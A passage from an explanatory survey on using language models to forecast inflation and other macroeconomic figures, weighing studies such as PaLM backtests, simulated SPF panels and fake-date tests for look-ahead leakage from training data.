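The temperature result is more troubling. At a temperature of zero, PaLM still beat the professionals in 2022 but no longer beat them in 2020, 2021 or overall. At the default setting, the median of the 509 answers did as well as the mean, so a few very high answers can't explain the better result there. At the maximum temperature of 1, the MSE was 3.22. PaLM therefore beat the professionals at two of the three settings, but someone who had asked only for its most likely answer, by setting the temperature to zero, would have concluded that it was no better than they were.

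### Whether PaLM kept to the date

Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici argue that PaLM used only information available by the date it was told to pretend it was. When they set that date to January 1, 2020, its answer was that Queen Elizabeth II, who died in 2022, was alive. Its sample forecast for February 15, 2020 had inflation rising from 1.7 to 2.1 percent over the following year, with no sign of the pandemic's effects, while the one for May 15 started at 0.6 percent. Its forecasts also differed systematically from actual inflation. Yet when the researchers asked for the historical figures without the pretend date, PaLM reproduced them closely, so it could recall the outcomes but did not present them as forecasts.

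These checks make plain copying unlikely, but a much weaker influence could have produced the whole result. Let f be the forecast that the model would have made without any later knowledge, and y the outcome. Suppose that later knowledge moves the answer a fraction λ of the way from f to y:

answer = f + λ(y − f)

error = y − answer = (1 − λ)(y − f)

The MSE is then (1 − λ)² times what it would have been without leakage. If PaLM without leakage were only as accurate as the SPF, a λ of 0.27 would give it a relative MSE of 0.53. An uncontaminated forecast of 2.5 percent for a quarter when inflation was actually 6.5 percent would become 3.6 percent. On a chart, this would look like an ordinary forecast that had underestimated the surge.

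The calculation doesn't show that this happened, and some of the sample answers suggest that it didn't always. The answer for May 2020 put inflation a year later at 2.2 percent, but it was nearly 5. There is also an innocent explanation for PaLM's success. For each forecast date, the researchers estimated how strongly the forecasts returned to a normal level from one quarter to the next. The average coefficient was 0.47 for the SPF, meaning that its forecasts closed roughly half of the remaining gap each quarter, and 0.01 for PaLM. PaLM's forecasts therefore tended to keep inflation where it was, which worked very well in 2021 and most of 2022. The sample ends just as inflation was coming down, when forecasting no change would have led to larger errors.

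However, the only quarter that PaLM got noticeably wrong in the recall check was the first quarter of 2023, probably because its training text did not yet contain the figure. Its nowcast for that quarter was also very poor, which is what one would expect if knowledge of the outcomes had improved its other nowcasts. But this is a single observation, and extrapolating the high inflation of 2022 would have produced the same nowcast error.

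The study acknowledges most of these limits, and the abstract of the published version calls the forecasts "in-sample". The researchers chose the prompt's wording by trial and error because small changes could alter the answers. Exact replication is also difficult because developers keep replacing their models. By February 2024, it had become very hard to get numerical forecasts from the chatbot that succeeded PaLM's. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) later introduced formal tests for bias in such backtests, and none of the modern models it tested passed.

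### A simulated panel of SPF forecasters

Later studies kept the pretend date but put much more into the prompt. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) tried to recreate the SPF panel person by person in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*. The published SPF data don't identify who made which forecast, but the Philadelphia Fed thanks most participants by name. The researchers looked these people up and wrote a persona for each, which told the model whose role to play and gave that forecaster's name, education, job, employer, location and country of origin.

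Each prompt also supplied recent economic data as they stood at the time and the SPF's median forecasts from the previous quarter. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then filled in the survey for every persona and every quarter from 1999 to 2023, forecasting more than 20 variables at five horizons. The model's training text ran to October 2023, so it could have included nearly all of those outcomes. A separate test covered 2024, after the cut-off.

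For real GDP and unemployment, the median of the simulated panel was closer to the outcome than the SPF median in 63 to 81 percent of quarters, depending on the horizon. The table compares mean absolute errors, in percentage points, for the most relevant rates.

| Variable and horizon | Simulated panel, 1999–2023 | SPF, 1999–2023 | Simulated panel, 2024 | SPF, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPI inflation, current quarter | 1.84 | 1.98 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
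| CPI inflation, 1 quarter ahead | 2.36 | 2.14 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| Unemployment, current quarter | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Unemployment, 1 quarter ahead | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 3-month Treasury bill, current quarter | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 3-month Treasury bill, 1 quarter ahead | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 10-year Treasury bond, current quarter | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
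| 10-year Treasury bond, 1 quarter ahead | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Over 1999 to 2023, the simulated panel had the lower error in four of these eight rows. It also did slightly better on all four variables four quarters ahead. In 2024, the SPF did better in every row. Leakage would produce this pattern, but 2024 has only four outcomes for the current quarter and three for one quarter ahead.

The 2024 test has a different problem with GDP. Real GDP was around 23 trillion dollars, and the simulated panel's average error for the current quarter was 0.12 billion, compared with 118 billion for the SPF. Its error was 0.00 for all seven listed components of GDP. No forecaster is that accurate, and the panel's own error one quarter ahead was an ordinary 138 billion. In later conference slides, Hansen and colleagues describe the data in the prompt as running "up to quarter t", the quarter being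 forecast. The prompts most likely contained the GDP figures that the model was supposed to predict. If so, the leakage came from the prompt, and no training cut-off could have prevented it.

Some of the results for 1999 to 2023 look unreliable too. The PCE inflation outcomes include a quarter at −40.9 percent, which never occurred and may reflect a change in the index's base year. For nominal GDP, the simulated panel's error was larger for the current quarter than for the next one, which suggests the dates or units don't always match.

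### Where the simulated panel's information came from

Hansen and colleagues reran the survey with parts of the prompt removed. Dropping the personas raised forecast error by an average of 14 percent for the current quarter and 6 percent four quarters ahead, but for most variables the change was not statistically significant. For current-quarter CPI inflation, the forecasts were 10 percent more accurate without personas.

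Also removing the economic data raised the average increase in error for the current quarter to 31 percent. Removing the previous SPF medians as well made errors almost nine times as large as with the full prompt. The researchers conclude that past human forecasts contain valuable information, such as intuition and context, that the model can extract.

The increase in error varied widely around that average. The largest increases were in variables measured in dollars, such as federal spending, where a model that doesn't know which base year the question assumes can be very far off. For CPI inflation, unemployment and both Treasury rates, errors rose by only 2 to 14 percent when the prompt contained nothing but the date and the question. The current-quarter error for unemployment, about 0.35 points, was still slightly lower than the SPF's. With no data in the prompt, the model could only have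 drawn on its training text, which contained the outcomes.

To rule out leakage, the researchers asked the model directly for the historical value of each variable. Its recall errors were on average about 17 times as large as its nowcast errors, so they concluded that it was forecasting instead of recalling. But the dollar variables again dominate this average. The recall error was 38 times the nowcast error for real GDP, but only 1.03 times for unemployment, 1.09 for CPI inflation, 0.91 for the Treasury bill rate and 0.72 for the ten-year rate. The model recalled these four rates about as accurately as it nowcast them, or more accurately, so the test gives no reason to dismiss leakage for the variables that most people would want forecast.

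It can be hard to tell from the forecasts alone whether a model is using information from after the simulated date. While the Fed held interest rates near zero after the financial crisis, SPF panelists kept predicting that the Treasury bill rate would rise within a year. The simulated panel's forecasts stayed near zero until the increases that began in 2015. Training data about those years could explain this, but repeating the latest rate would have produced nearly the same forecasts.

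Paredes (2025), who discussed *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* at a Banco de España conference, praised its precautions but thought look-ahead bias remained a concern. He called the accuracy in 2024 only comparable and asked for more evidence. He also noted that the SPF may be the wrong benchmark if the aim is accuracy, and that researchers could give past SPF medians to statistical models too. A simpler test would repeat the previous SPF median unchanged. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much a language model improves on the human forecasts in its prompt.

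### Thousands of personas for the euro area

Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, ran a similar experiment on the ECB SPF and directly tested whether personas help. They filtered a public collection of about 370 million short descriptions of people down to 2,368 neutral ones focused on European monetary policy. For each of 50 survey rounds, from the first quarter of 2013 to the second quarter of 2025, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer once with each persona and 100 times without one.

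The prompts differed only in the persona. Each included the date of the round, the latest data, the previous round's median forecasts and the full text of the ECB's most recent policy statement. The questions covered annual figures for the current year, the next two years and a longer-term horizon.

The six rounds from 2024 and 2025 came after the model's stated cut-off of October 2023. The model version used dates from November 2024, before the annual figures for 2024 were complete, so those figures can't have been in its training data. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points. HICP is the harmonized price index that the ECB uses, and core HICP excludes energy, food, alcohol and tobacco.

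| Variable and horizon | GPT-4o, 2013–2023 | ECB SPF, 2013–2023 | GPT-4o, 2024–2025 | ECB SPF, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HICP inflation, this year | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| HICP inflation, next year | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Core inflation, this year | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Core inflation, next year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GDP growth, this year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
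| GDP growth, next year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Unemployment, this year | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Unemployment, next year | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

GPT-4o was about as accurate as the professionals both before and after the cut-off, with no general deterioration. This is more encouraging than the 2024 results for the simulated SPF panel, but six rounds are few, and they provide less evidence than their number suggests. All four 2024 rounds asked about the same annual figure for 2024. The annual figures for 2025 did not exist when the paper appeared in November 2025, so any scores for that year must rest on incomplete data.

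The previous medians in the prompt also make a near tie likely. The January 2013 prompt, for example, included the last panel's inflation forecast of 1.8 percent for both 2013 and 2014. Professional forecasts for a whole year usually change little in three months, so a model with no forecasting skill could have been nearly as accurate as the new panel by staying close to these figures.

The 2,368 personas made no measurable difference to accuracy. Average errors with and without them differed by 0.01 points, well within chance (p = 0.31). The answers also varied little from persona to persona. For current-year inflation, the standard deviation across personas was 0.03 points in a typical round, compared with 0.16 across the human panel, and at least half of the personas usually gave exactly the same number. Averaging their forecasts can therefore reduce the mean squared error by at most 0.03²,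 or 0.0009.

### Personas who remember the 1970s

In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović used personas to test whether economists with experience of the 1970s would have expected more inflation in 2021 than younger ones. An "experienced" persona had worked through the oil embargo, the stagflation that followed and the Fed's fight against inflation under Paul Volcker. A "young" persona had started work in the mid-2000s, and a neutral prompt gave no career history.

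Stevanović ran each of the three prompts with data from January, April, July and October 2021, five times on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and five times on ChatGPT-4o, which produced 120 forecast paths. Here the personas clearly mattered:

| Data from | Experienced persona, 2021 average | Young persona, 2021 average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.87 | 2.42 | 1.45 |
| April | 5.33 | 3.63 | 1.70 |
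| October | 6.08 | 5.70 | 0.38 |

Inflation actually averaged 6.93 percent on the study's measure, which annualizes each month's price rise. Both models had read about this in training, so every one of the 120 paths could be contaminated. Stevanović accepts this and relies only on the gap between personas. If μ is the average forecast that a persona would produce without leakage, and if leakage shifts both personas' forecasts by the same amount λ, then

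gap = (μ_experienced + λ) − (μ_young + λ) = μ_experienced − μ_young

and the leakage cancels out, however large it is.

The weak point is the assumption that λ is the same for both prompts. Articles about the 2021 surge often compared it with the 1970s, so a prompt that mentions the oil embargo and Volcker may lead the model to recall more about 2021 than a prompt about the 2008 crisis. Stevanović acknowledges this risk but considers it small, partly because the neutral prompt's forecasts always fell between those from the other two. He also argues that a difference in recall would be unlikely to produce a gap that narrows over the year.

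But the annual gap narrowed mostly because the October prompt already contained nine months of data, which both annual averages include. For the last three months, the experienced persona forecast 5.9, 5.5 and 5.2 percent, and the young persona forecast 4.6, 3.9 and 3.5. The forecasts differ by about 1.5 points a month, and averaging those three differences over twelve months gives the reported gap of 0.38. In January, with all twelve months still to forecast, the gap was 1.45 points a month. The personas therefore disagreed about future months as much in October as in January, so the narrower annual gap is little evidence against differential recall.

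The results probably differ from those of the other two studies because the personas contain different information. A university degree or an employer's address has little bearing on where inflation is heading, but describing a career shaped by the 1970s effectively instructs the model to take high inflation seriously. That instruction improved the forecasts for 2021, but Stevanović chose it after seeing how 2021 turned out. The same persona would probably have done badly in the early 2010s, when rapid money creation didn't lead to a surge in consumer prices.

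## Testing whether a model already knows the outcome

Researchers have developed several tests for leakage in backtests. Some measure what a model has memorized. Others are meant to detect whether this memorized information affects its forecasts, which is harder.

### A definition of leakage

Write an economic outcome y as the sum of a part that was predictable at the forecast origin and a part that was not:

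y = μ + ε

Here μ is the best forecast that anyone could have made with the information available, and ε is the shock, the effect of everything that no one could have foreseen. An honest forecast may be good or bad, but it uses only earlier information, so over many dates it is uncorrelated with ε. A forecast that is correlated with ε contains information from the future. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, use this definition and write a contaminated forecast as

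forecast = μ + γLε

L measures how much of this outcome the model memorized in training, and γ measures how strongly the model draws on such memories when it forecasts. Both run from 0 to 1. The expected squared error falls from Var(ε) to (1 − γL)² Var(ε), as in the earlier calculation for PaLM, with γL in place of λ. Separating γ from L is useful because a model could memorize every inflation figure (L = 1) and still use none of them (γ = 0), which is roughly what Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici believe about PaLM.

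Researchers can't check the correlation directly, because they observe y but not μ or ε. They could substitute the SPF's forecast for μ and test whether the model's forecasts correlate with the SPF's errors. But this assumes that the panel used all the available information, and Eliseev and Seleznev criticize an earlier test for relying on that assumption. If the panelists overlooked something in early 2021, a model that took it into account would look contaminated even if it had never seen the outcome.

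### Why one answer can have two explanations

Suppose a model is told that it is May 2005 and the Fed's policy rate is 3 percent, and it forecasts 5 percent for May 2006. Eliseev and Seleznev print an answer like this from Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model. The explanation cites the Fed's behavior in the 1990s and counts eight quarter-point rises. The Fed did raise the rate to 5 percent in May 2006. The answer could reflect good reasoning, or the model could have remembered the rate and produced a plausible argument for it.

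Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, prove that no set of answers from a model can settle whether it already knows the outcome. Settling this would require knowing what the same model would have forecast if its training had stopped at the forecast origin. Since no one can observe that forecast, any answer from the actual model is compatible with any value of it. Even a bad forecast doesn't rule out knowledge of the outcome, because the model may be reproducing what economists believed at the time, which is also in its training data. Further training to make the model "forget" later events doesn't help, since its answers can't show whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed.

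The result is so broad because it assumes nothing about how memory affects answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) proves a similar result for backtest scores, but also shows that a researcher can estimate leakage with one suitable outside reference, such as a known training cut-off or a second model that can't have seen the outcomes. The estimate then depends on assumptions about that reference.

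In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue that a model's accuracy on a dataset shows how it will perform on new data only if the dataset doesn't overlap with the training data, a condition they call "no training leakage". Because companies rarely disclose their training data, Ludwig et al. recommend using models with fixed, published parameters or time-stamped training text, and testing them only on documents published later.

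A test of macroeconomic forecasts has to rule out more than the model's exposure to the test documents. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model can learn an outcome from the rest of its training text even if it never saw the researcher's input. For example, removing the official CPI tables from the training text would achieve little, because news reports, speeches and later histories repeat the same figures.

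### What GPT-4o remembers

The simplest test is to ask the model for the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave an August 2024 version of GPT-4o only the name of a variable and a date, and asked for the figure, with the temperature set to zero. OpenAI gives October 2023 as this model's training cut-off. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Variable | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
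|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The period before the cut-off has 405 months (134 quarters for GDP), and the period after it has only 17 months (6 quarters). GPT-4o's average error for the monthly change in payroll employment, a volatile series, was 0.00 percent over the last nine years before the cut-off and 97 percent after it.

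A model that gives inflation to within 0.04 points for three decades is recalling the figures, because no forecaster could be that accurate. But a recall test is conclusive only when the model answers correctly. If it answers incorrectly, another prompt might still bring out the right figure, so the test gives a lower bound on what the model has stored.

Adding context can make recall look better than it is. GPT-4o's average error for Apple's month-end share price was 36 percent given only the date, and 6 percent when the prompt included the previous two months' prices. Lopez-Lira and colleagues take such improvements as evidence that context helps a model recall more, but part of the improvement must have a simpler cause, because a model that just repeated the last price would also have a small error. The direction of the price change is a better measure, and the share of correct answers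 on direction rose from 73 to 84 percent with the added context.

Good recall shows only that L is high. It can't show that γ is above zero, which would mean that the model uses these memories when forecasting.

### Instructions and masking

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tested instructions to ignore later information. They told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. The result depended on where they put the instruction. It had no visible effect in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. GPT-4o's average error was 0.11 points before 2011 and 0.05 points afterwards, and in both periods it correctly said whether growth was above 2.5 percent about 98 percent of the time. For the six quarters after its real training cut-off, it was correct only 40 percent of the time.

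When the instruction also appeared in the user's message, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters after 2010. Its average error on the other 13 rose to 0.59 points, and almost all of those answers were too high. The model may have been genuinely forecasting, or it may have been withholding figures it could recall.

The researchers also tried a moving limit, asking GPT-4o for each day's closing level of the S&P 500 stock index and telling it not to use anything it knew from after the previous day. Its average error was 0.81 percent. That is weak evidence that it used later knowledge, because a model that followed the instruction and repeated the previous day's close from memory would do about as well. Better evidence is that GPT-4o got the direction right on 70 percent of days before its training cut-off and on only 42 percent afterwards.

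Masking removes names and dates that could prompt a model to recall the outcome. It works only if the model can't infer them from the remaining text, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that it often can. They replaced names, numbers, places and dates in companies' earnings calls with placeholders and asked GPT-4o to identify the source. GPT-4o named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in 31 percent of calls by companies in the smallest third by market value. It also gave the right quarter and year for 93 percent of Apple's calls, but for less than 7 percent of calls by the other six large technology companies.

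Single short items are harder to date. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (Izadyar, 2026) asked GPT-4o for the year of undated economic releases, each showing the indicator's name, the actual and previous figures, and the consensus forecast. Averaged across the years 1996 to 2024, 5.6 percent of the model's guesses were right, compared with 3.4 percent for random guesses among the 29 years.

A macroeconomic forecaster usually needs more than one release, though, and a series of figures can reveal the date. For example, a jump in U.S. unemployment from 4.4 to 14.7 percent in one month can only be April 2020. Disguising the numbers as well would remove much of the information a genuine forecast needs, so if the model did badly, it would be unclear whether it lacked skill or information.

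### Accuracy before and after the training cut-off

Leakage is the obvious explanation when a model forecasts much better before its training cut-off than after it, but accuracy can also fall because the model's legitimate knowledge of recent events becomes less useful over time. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on yes-or-no questions about future events, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cut-off so that none of the models could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions.

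The comparison can also miss leakage. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that when few outcomes fall after the cut-off, even a large drop in accuracy may not be statistically detectable. They conclude that researchers with enough later data should make it their main test, and that those without enough learn little from using it as a check.

A better method looks only at outcomes close to the cut-off. Honest accuracy should change gradually from month to month, while memory of outcomes should stop abruptly. The estimate of leakage is therefore the jump in error at the boundary:

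jump = average error just after the cut-off − average error just before it

Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers with forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. They measured error as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. GPT-5.5's advantage over the earlier models fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cut-off, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.057 to 0.124. When they compared GPT-5.5 and three other models with models from other companies, none of the four had a significant jump in relative error at its own cut-off. That comparison could reliably detect only jumps of about 0.05 to 0.11 or more, so it could have missed smaller leaks.

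The method needs many outcomes on both sides of the boundary. The GPT-5.5 result used 399 questions from within 90 days of the cut-off. That window contains only about six monthly inflation figures and two quarterly GDP figures, far too few to detect a jump. Training text also contains little about the last weeks before a cut-off, because people keep writing about events for months afterwards, so the jump may be small even if leakage is severe for earlier years.

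### Two models with different cut-offs

Economists can use a second model to estimate how much accuracy would have changed without leakage. Suppose model A's training text covers a certain period and model B's stops before it. Economists measure how much each model's accuracy changes between that period and a later one that neither model's training text covers, then take the difference between the two changes. This difference-in-differences estimate measures leakage if both models' accuracy would have changed by the same amount without it.

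The method needs a comparison model that closely matches the model being tested. With a well-matched comparison model, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in any of the five models they checked. When they substituted GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, the leakage estimate for their main model rose to 0.055. A weak model benefits less from recent knowledge, so the method counts the stronger model's legitimate advantage as leakage.

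Izadyar used the same idea on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, whose training data end in October 2023 and September 2021. Both models labeled economic releases as good or bad for a currency, and Izadyar averaged the labels into a monthly index for each model. The gap between the two indices didn't change significantly after September 2021. Izadyar acknowledges that two years may be too short to detect small differences. A more basic problem is that the regression compares the indices' average levels, not their accuracy. Hindsight would raise the index in some months and lower it in others, which could leave the average unchanged.

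Izadyar also tested recall more directly by asking GPT-4o whether each currency had risen or fallen in each month and building an imaginary portfolio from the answers. The portfolio's returns were unrelated to those of the trading strategy based on the labels. Simple recall of currency movements is therefore unlikely to explain the strategy's profits, although the test covers only what GPT-4o recalls when asked directly.

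### Whether memories reach the forecast

Zhang and Stadie measured how much leakage improves forecasts by planting outcomes in a model's training data. They trained two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens (words and pieces of words), except that invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. A single article stating the outcome lowered the first copy's average squared error by about 0.01 relative to the second's, and 64 articles lowered it by 0.063. The copies' errors did not differ on questions with no articles. Since a monthly inflation figure appears in far more than 64 articles, this is strong evidence that ordinary training text could affect forecasts, although the study covered only yes-or-no questions and one base model.

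With 64 articles per question, the gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. The formula for contaminated forecasts predicts this kind of pattern. Leakage that closes a given fraction of the gap between each forecast and the outcome removes the same share of every squared error. For example, closing half of the gap removes 75 percent. The gain is therefore largest for the outcomes that a forecast without leakage would have missed by the most.

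About 70 percent of the SPF's total squared error came from forecasts made in 2021. If PaLM had started with forecasts exactly as accurate as the SPF's and then moved each one a constant fraction of the way toward the actual outcome, 70 percent of its advantage would have come from that year. The actual share was 77 percent. Persistent forecasts of high inflation would also have gained most in 2021, so the timing of PaLM's advantage doesn't show whether it came from such forecasts or from outcomes in its training data.

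Gao and colleagues developed a way to test for leakage in an existing model. They first ask about the outcome using only a name and a date, for example whether Kodak's share price rose or fell on July 29, 2020. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Instead of using the answer itself, they take the probabilities that the model assigns to the three words:

recall = P(up) + P(down)

When asked about Kodak on a day its shares soared after news of a government loan, Meta's Llama 3.3 gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. On 7,806 similar questions about 2024, which is after the model's training cut-off, recall never exceeded 0.0001.

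They then ask the same model for a forecast in the ordinary way, showing it a headline and asking whether the news is good, neutral or bad for the share price. Finally, they estimate the regression

outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × recall + β₃ × (forecast × recall) + error

A positive β₃ means that forecasts are more informative when the model's recall is higher, as we would expect if recall were influencing the forecasts. In a sample of 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, each one-step increase in the model's rating was associated with a next-day return that was 0.14 percentage points higher when recall was zero and 0.30 points higher when recall was one, a highly significant difference (t = 3.64). Forecasts of companies' investment spending showed a similar but weaker pattern (t = 2.01).

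The result could also arise without leakage, because a model is most likely to remember days with big news, and headlines on those days are probably more informative about the share price even to a reader who doesn't know the outcome. The interaction was not significant in 2024, which Gao and colleagues take as support for leakage. But recall was almost exactly zero throughout that year, so the regression had hardly any variation from which to estimate β₃.

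The method would be hard to apply to inflation or unemployment. It needs some outcomes the model has memorized and some it hasn't, and GPT-4o seems to have memorized nearly all of the monthly figures since 1990. There are also only a few hundred of these figures, compared with tens of thousands of headlines.

### Membership inference

Computer scientists use other methods to test whether a model was trained on a particular text. In the simplest, a researcher calculates the probability the model assigns to each successive word of the text. An unusually high average suggests that the model was trained on it. More elaborate methods adjust for how predictable the text would be to any model.

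These scores do little better than chance for models trained on very large bodies of text, according to research that Zhang and Stadie cite. Some apparent successes came from separating texts by the topics and words of their time, since the texts known to be in the training data were older than the others.

In most forecasting tests, even a perfectly accurate check for whether a model saw a particular document cannot rule out that the model knows the outcome. A model that never saw the Bureau of Labor Statistics' release for June 2022 could still have learned the inflation rate from a newspaper.

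### A fake date test, step by step

Eliseev and Seleznev change the date in a prompt and check whether the model's forecasts change. Their tests don't require asking the model about the outcome or comparing its forecasts with outcomes.

1. The first prompt says that today is May 15, 2005. It gives the Fed's policy rate (3.0 percent), GDP growth in the first quarter (3.6 percent) and inflation in April (3.5 percent), and asks for the policy rate one year later. It forbids the use of any other knowledge from after May 15, 2002.
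2. The second prompt gives the same three figures and the same 2002 limit, but says that today is February 15, 2030. It presents the figures as those for late 2029 and January 2030, and asks for the rate in February 2031.
3. The model answers each prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.7, which gives two distributions of forecasts.
4. For every possible interest rate, the researchers calculate the share of forecasts at or below it in each distribution. The largest gap between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
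5. They pool the 200 forecasts, divide them at random into two groups of 100, and calculate the statistic again. After 10,000 repetitions, they know how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the original one.

Suppose that 70 of the 2005 forecasts are at or below 4.5 percent but only 40 of the 2030 forecasts are, and that the gap is smaller at every other value. The statistic is then 0.30. Dividing the forecasts at random would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand attempts, so the date must have affected the forecasts.

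The researchers repeated this for 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025, using Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to forecast the policy rate, inflation and GDP growth, for a total of 144,000 forecasts. With 80 dates, some small p-values would appear by chance, so they applied the standard Bonferroni correction, multiplying the smallest p-value by 80. All three models failed for all three variables, with corrected p-values no higher than 0.00008. The differences were especially large around the 2007 to 2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

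The test makes two assumptions. The first, which is the one being tested, is that the model uses only the three figures and knowledge from before the limit. The second is that a date far enough beyond the limit does not itself affect the forecast. To check the second assumption, the researchers moved the limit to August 2025, close to the models' release dates, and compared forecasts for later dates up to 2035. The models could not have learned anything about those years, so the forecasts should have been the same. They were mostly similar, but some of Qwen3's GDP forecasts varied with the month. The researchers reran Qwen3's GDP test with matching months, and large differences between real and fake dates remained.

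When the prompt gave the November 2008 figures (0.8 percent growth and 3.7 percent inflation) with their real date, the models' explanations usually described the start of a recession. When the prompt dated the same figures to 2030, the explanations focused more on the risk of inflation. Kimi-K2 referred to events after its 2005 limit, such as stress in the financial system. DeepSeek often cited no such events, but its forecasts also changed.

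These failures are strong evidence that the models don't follow the instruction, but they don't prove that the models used the outcomes. Economists already knew about the financial crisis in November 2008, so a model that used this knowledge broke the test's artificial 2005 limit without using information from after the forecast origin. The model may also have misread the prompt and treated the forecast origin as the limit.

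In the second test, the limit is the same as the real forecast date, so knowledge of the crisis is allowed. All three models failed this test as well. But forecasts for 2008 and 2030 could now differ simply because the model had more information about the circumstances of 2008. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias. A model that forecasts after its training cut-off won't have this background information, so its backtest may look too good even without leakage.

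Some answers clearly leaked information from after the forecast date. When asked to forecast inflation as if on August 15, 2008, Qwen3 cited a "sharp drop in oil and commodity prices in late 2008 and early 2009".

Passing would not have ruled out leakage either, because later information could shift both forecasts by the same amount. The tests also don't show how much of a model's accuracy comes from leakage. They are especially useful in macroeconomics because they don't need many outcomes. A researcher can test whether the instruction works for a single date by collecting as many answers as necessary for that date.

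### Leakage through web search

Web search can also bring later information into a backtest. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that search engines' date filters are unreliable. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, with results limited to January to September of that year. One result was dated January 14 but mentioned the prize. Publishers may update a page without changing its date, and an old article may appear beside new headlines or comments.

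The order of search results can also reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally known only during the pandemic. Even if every page was old, the ranking reflected what people later found important. A search for articles about inflation from early 2021 might similarly favor the few economists who correctly predicted a surge.

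Filtering out pages that mention later events can miss subtle leaks, and it can't correct a search ranking that reflects those events. It is safer to save a collection of reliably dated articles and rank them by simple word matching, or with software from before the forecast origin, although the results may be less relevant. Databases that replace old figures with revised ones also leak later information.

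Macroeconomic tests avoid one kind of leakage that Paleka and colleagues found in other forecasting benchmarks. If a test in 2025 includes the question of whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, a model can infer that she didn't, because the question could not otherwise have been settled before 2026. Official statistics are published on a schedule whether they are high or low, so a model can infer almost nothing about an inflation figure from the fact that it has been published.

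### When the training text really ends

Researchers need to know a model's training cut-off date to use any test that relies on it. Companies publish these dates to warn users about outdated answers, not to help researchers separate training data from test data. The published date may cover only the main stage of training, and later stages can add newer text.

Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when President Biden had met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2023. It replied that it had no record of a meeting, consistent with its stated cut-off of October 2023. When they told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The governments did not announce the meeting until November 8. The researchers caution that news reports in October had discussed a possible visit, so the model may have guessed.

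Lopez-Lira and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4o and counted October 2023 as the first month after the cut-off. If its training text ran somewhat later, the model had seen some text from a few of the months they treated as unseen. This would have raised its recall after the cut-off, so it can't explain the sharp fall.

Instructions added by the company can also contain news. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude chatbot reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's stated cut-off was November 2024.

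Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off, or counting only events after the model's release. The release date is a firm limit on the model's information as long as its parameters stay fixed and it receives no newer text through its instructions or web search. By early December 2026, fewer than 30 monthly inflation figures had come out since the release of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and only two or three had come out since the release of a model from autumn 2026.

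## Historical tests with models trained only on earlier text

A language model can't reproduce an outcome from its training text if that text ends before the outcome was known. Researchers call a model chronologically consistent if its developers trained it only on text written before a fixed date.

A single model of this kind can be tested only on the period after its training cut-off, and its knowledge becomes more out of date every year. A test over several decades therefore needs a series of models, usually one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) per year. For each forecast, researchers use the latest checkpoint whose training text ends before the forecast date. If each checkpoint's text ends on December 31, they use the 2020 checkpoint for all forecasts made in 2021 and switch to the 2021 checkpoint in January 2022.

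This rule leaves the model without recent knowledge. For a forecast made in November 2021, the 2020 checkpoint lacks more than ten months of news that professional forecasters had read. Researchers can put recent documents in the prompt, but *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) points out that any language model that selects those documents must also be trained only on earlier text, because otherwise its selection can reflect hindsight.

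### How researchers build them

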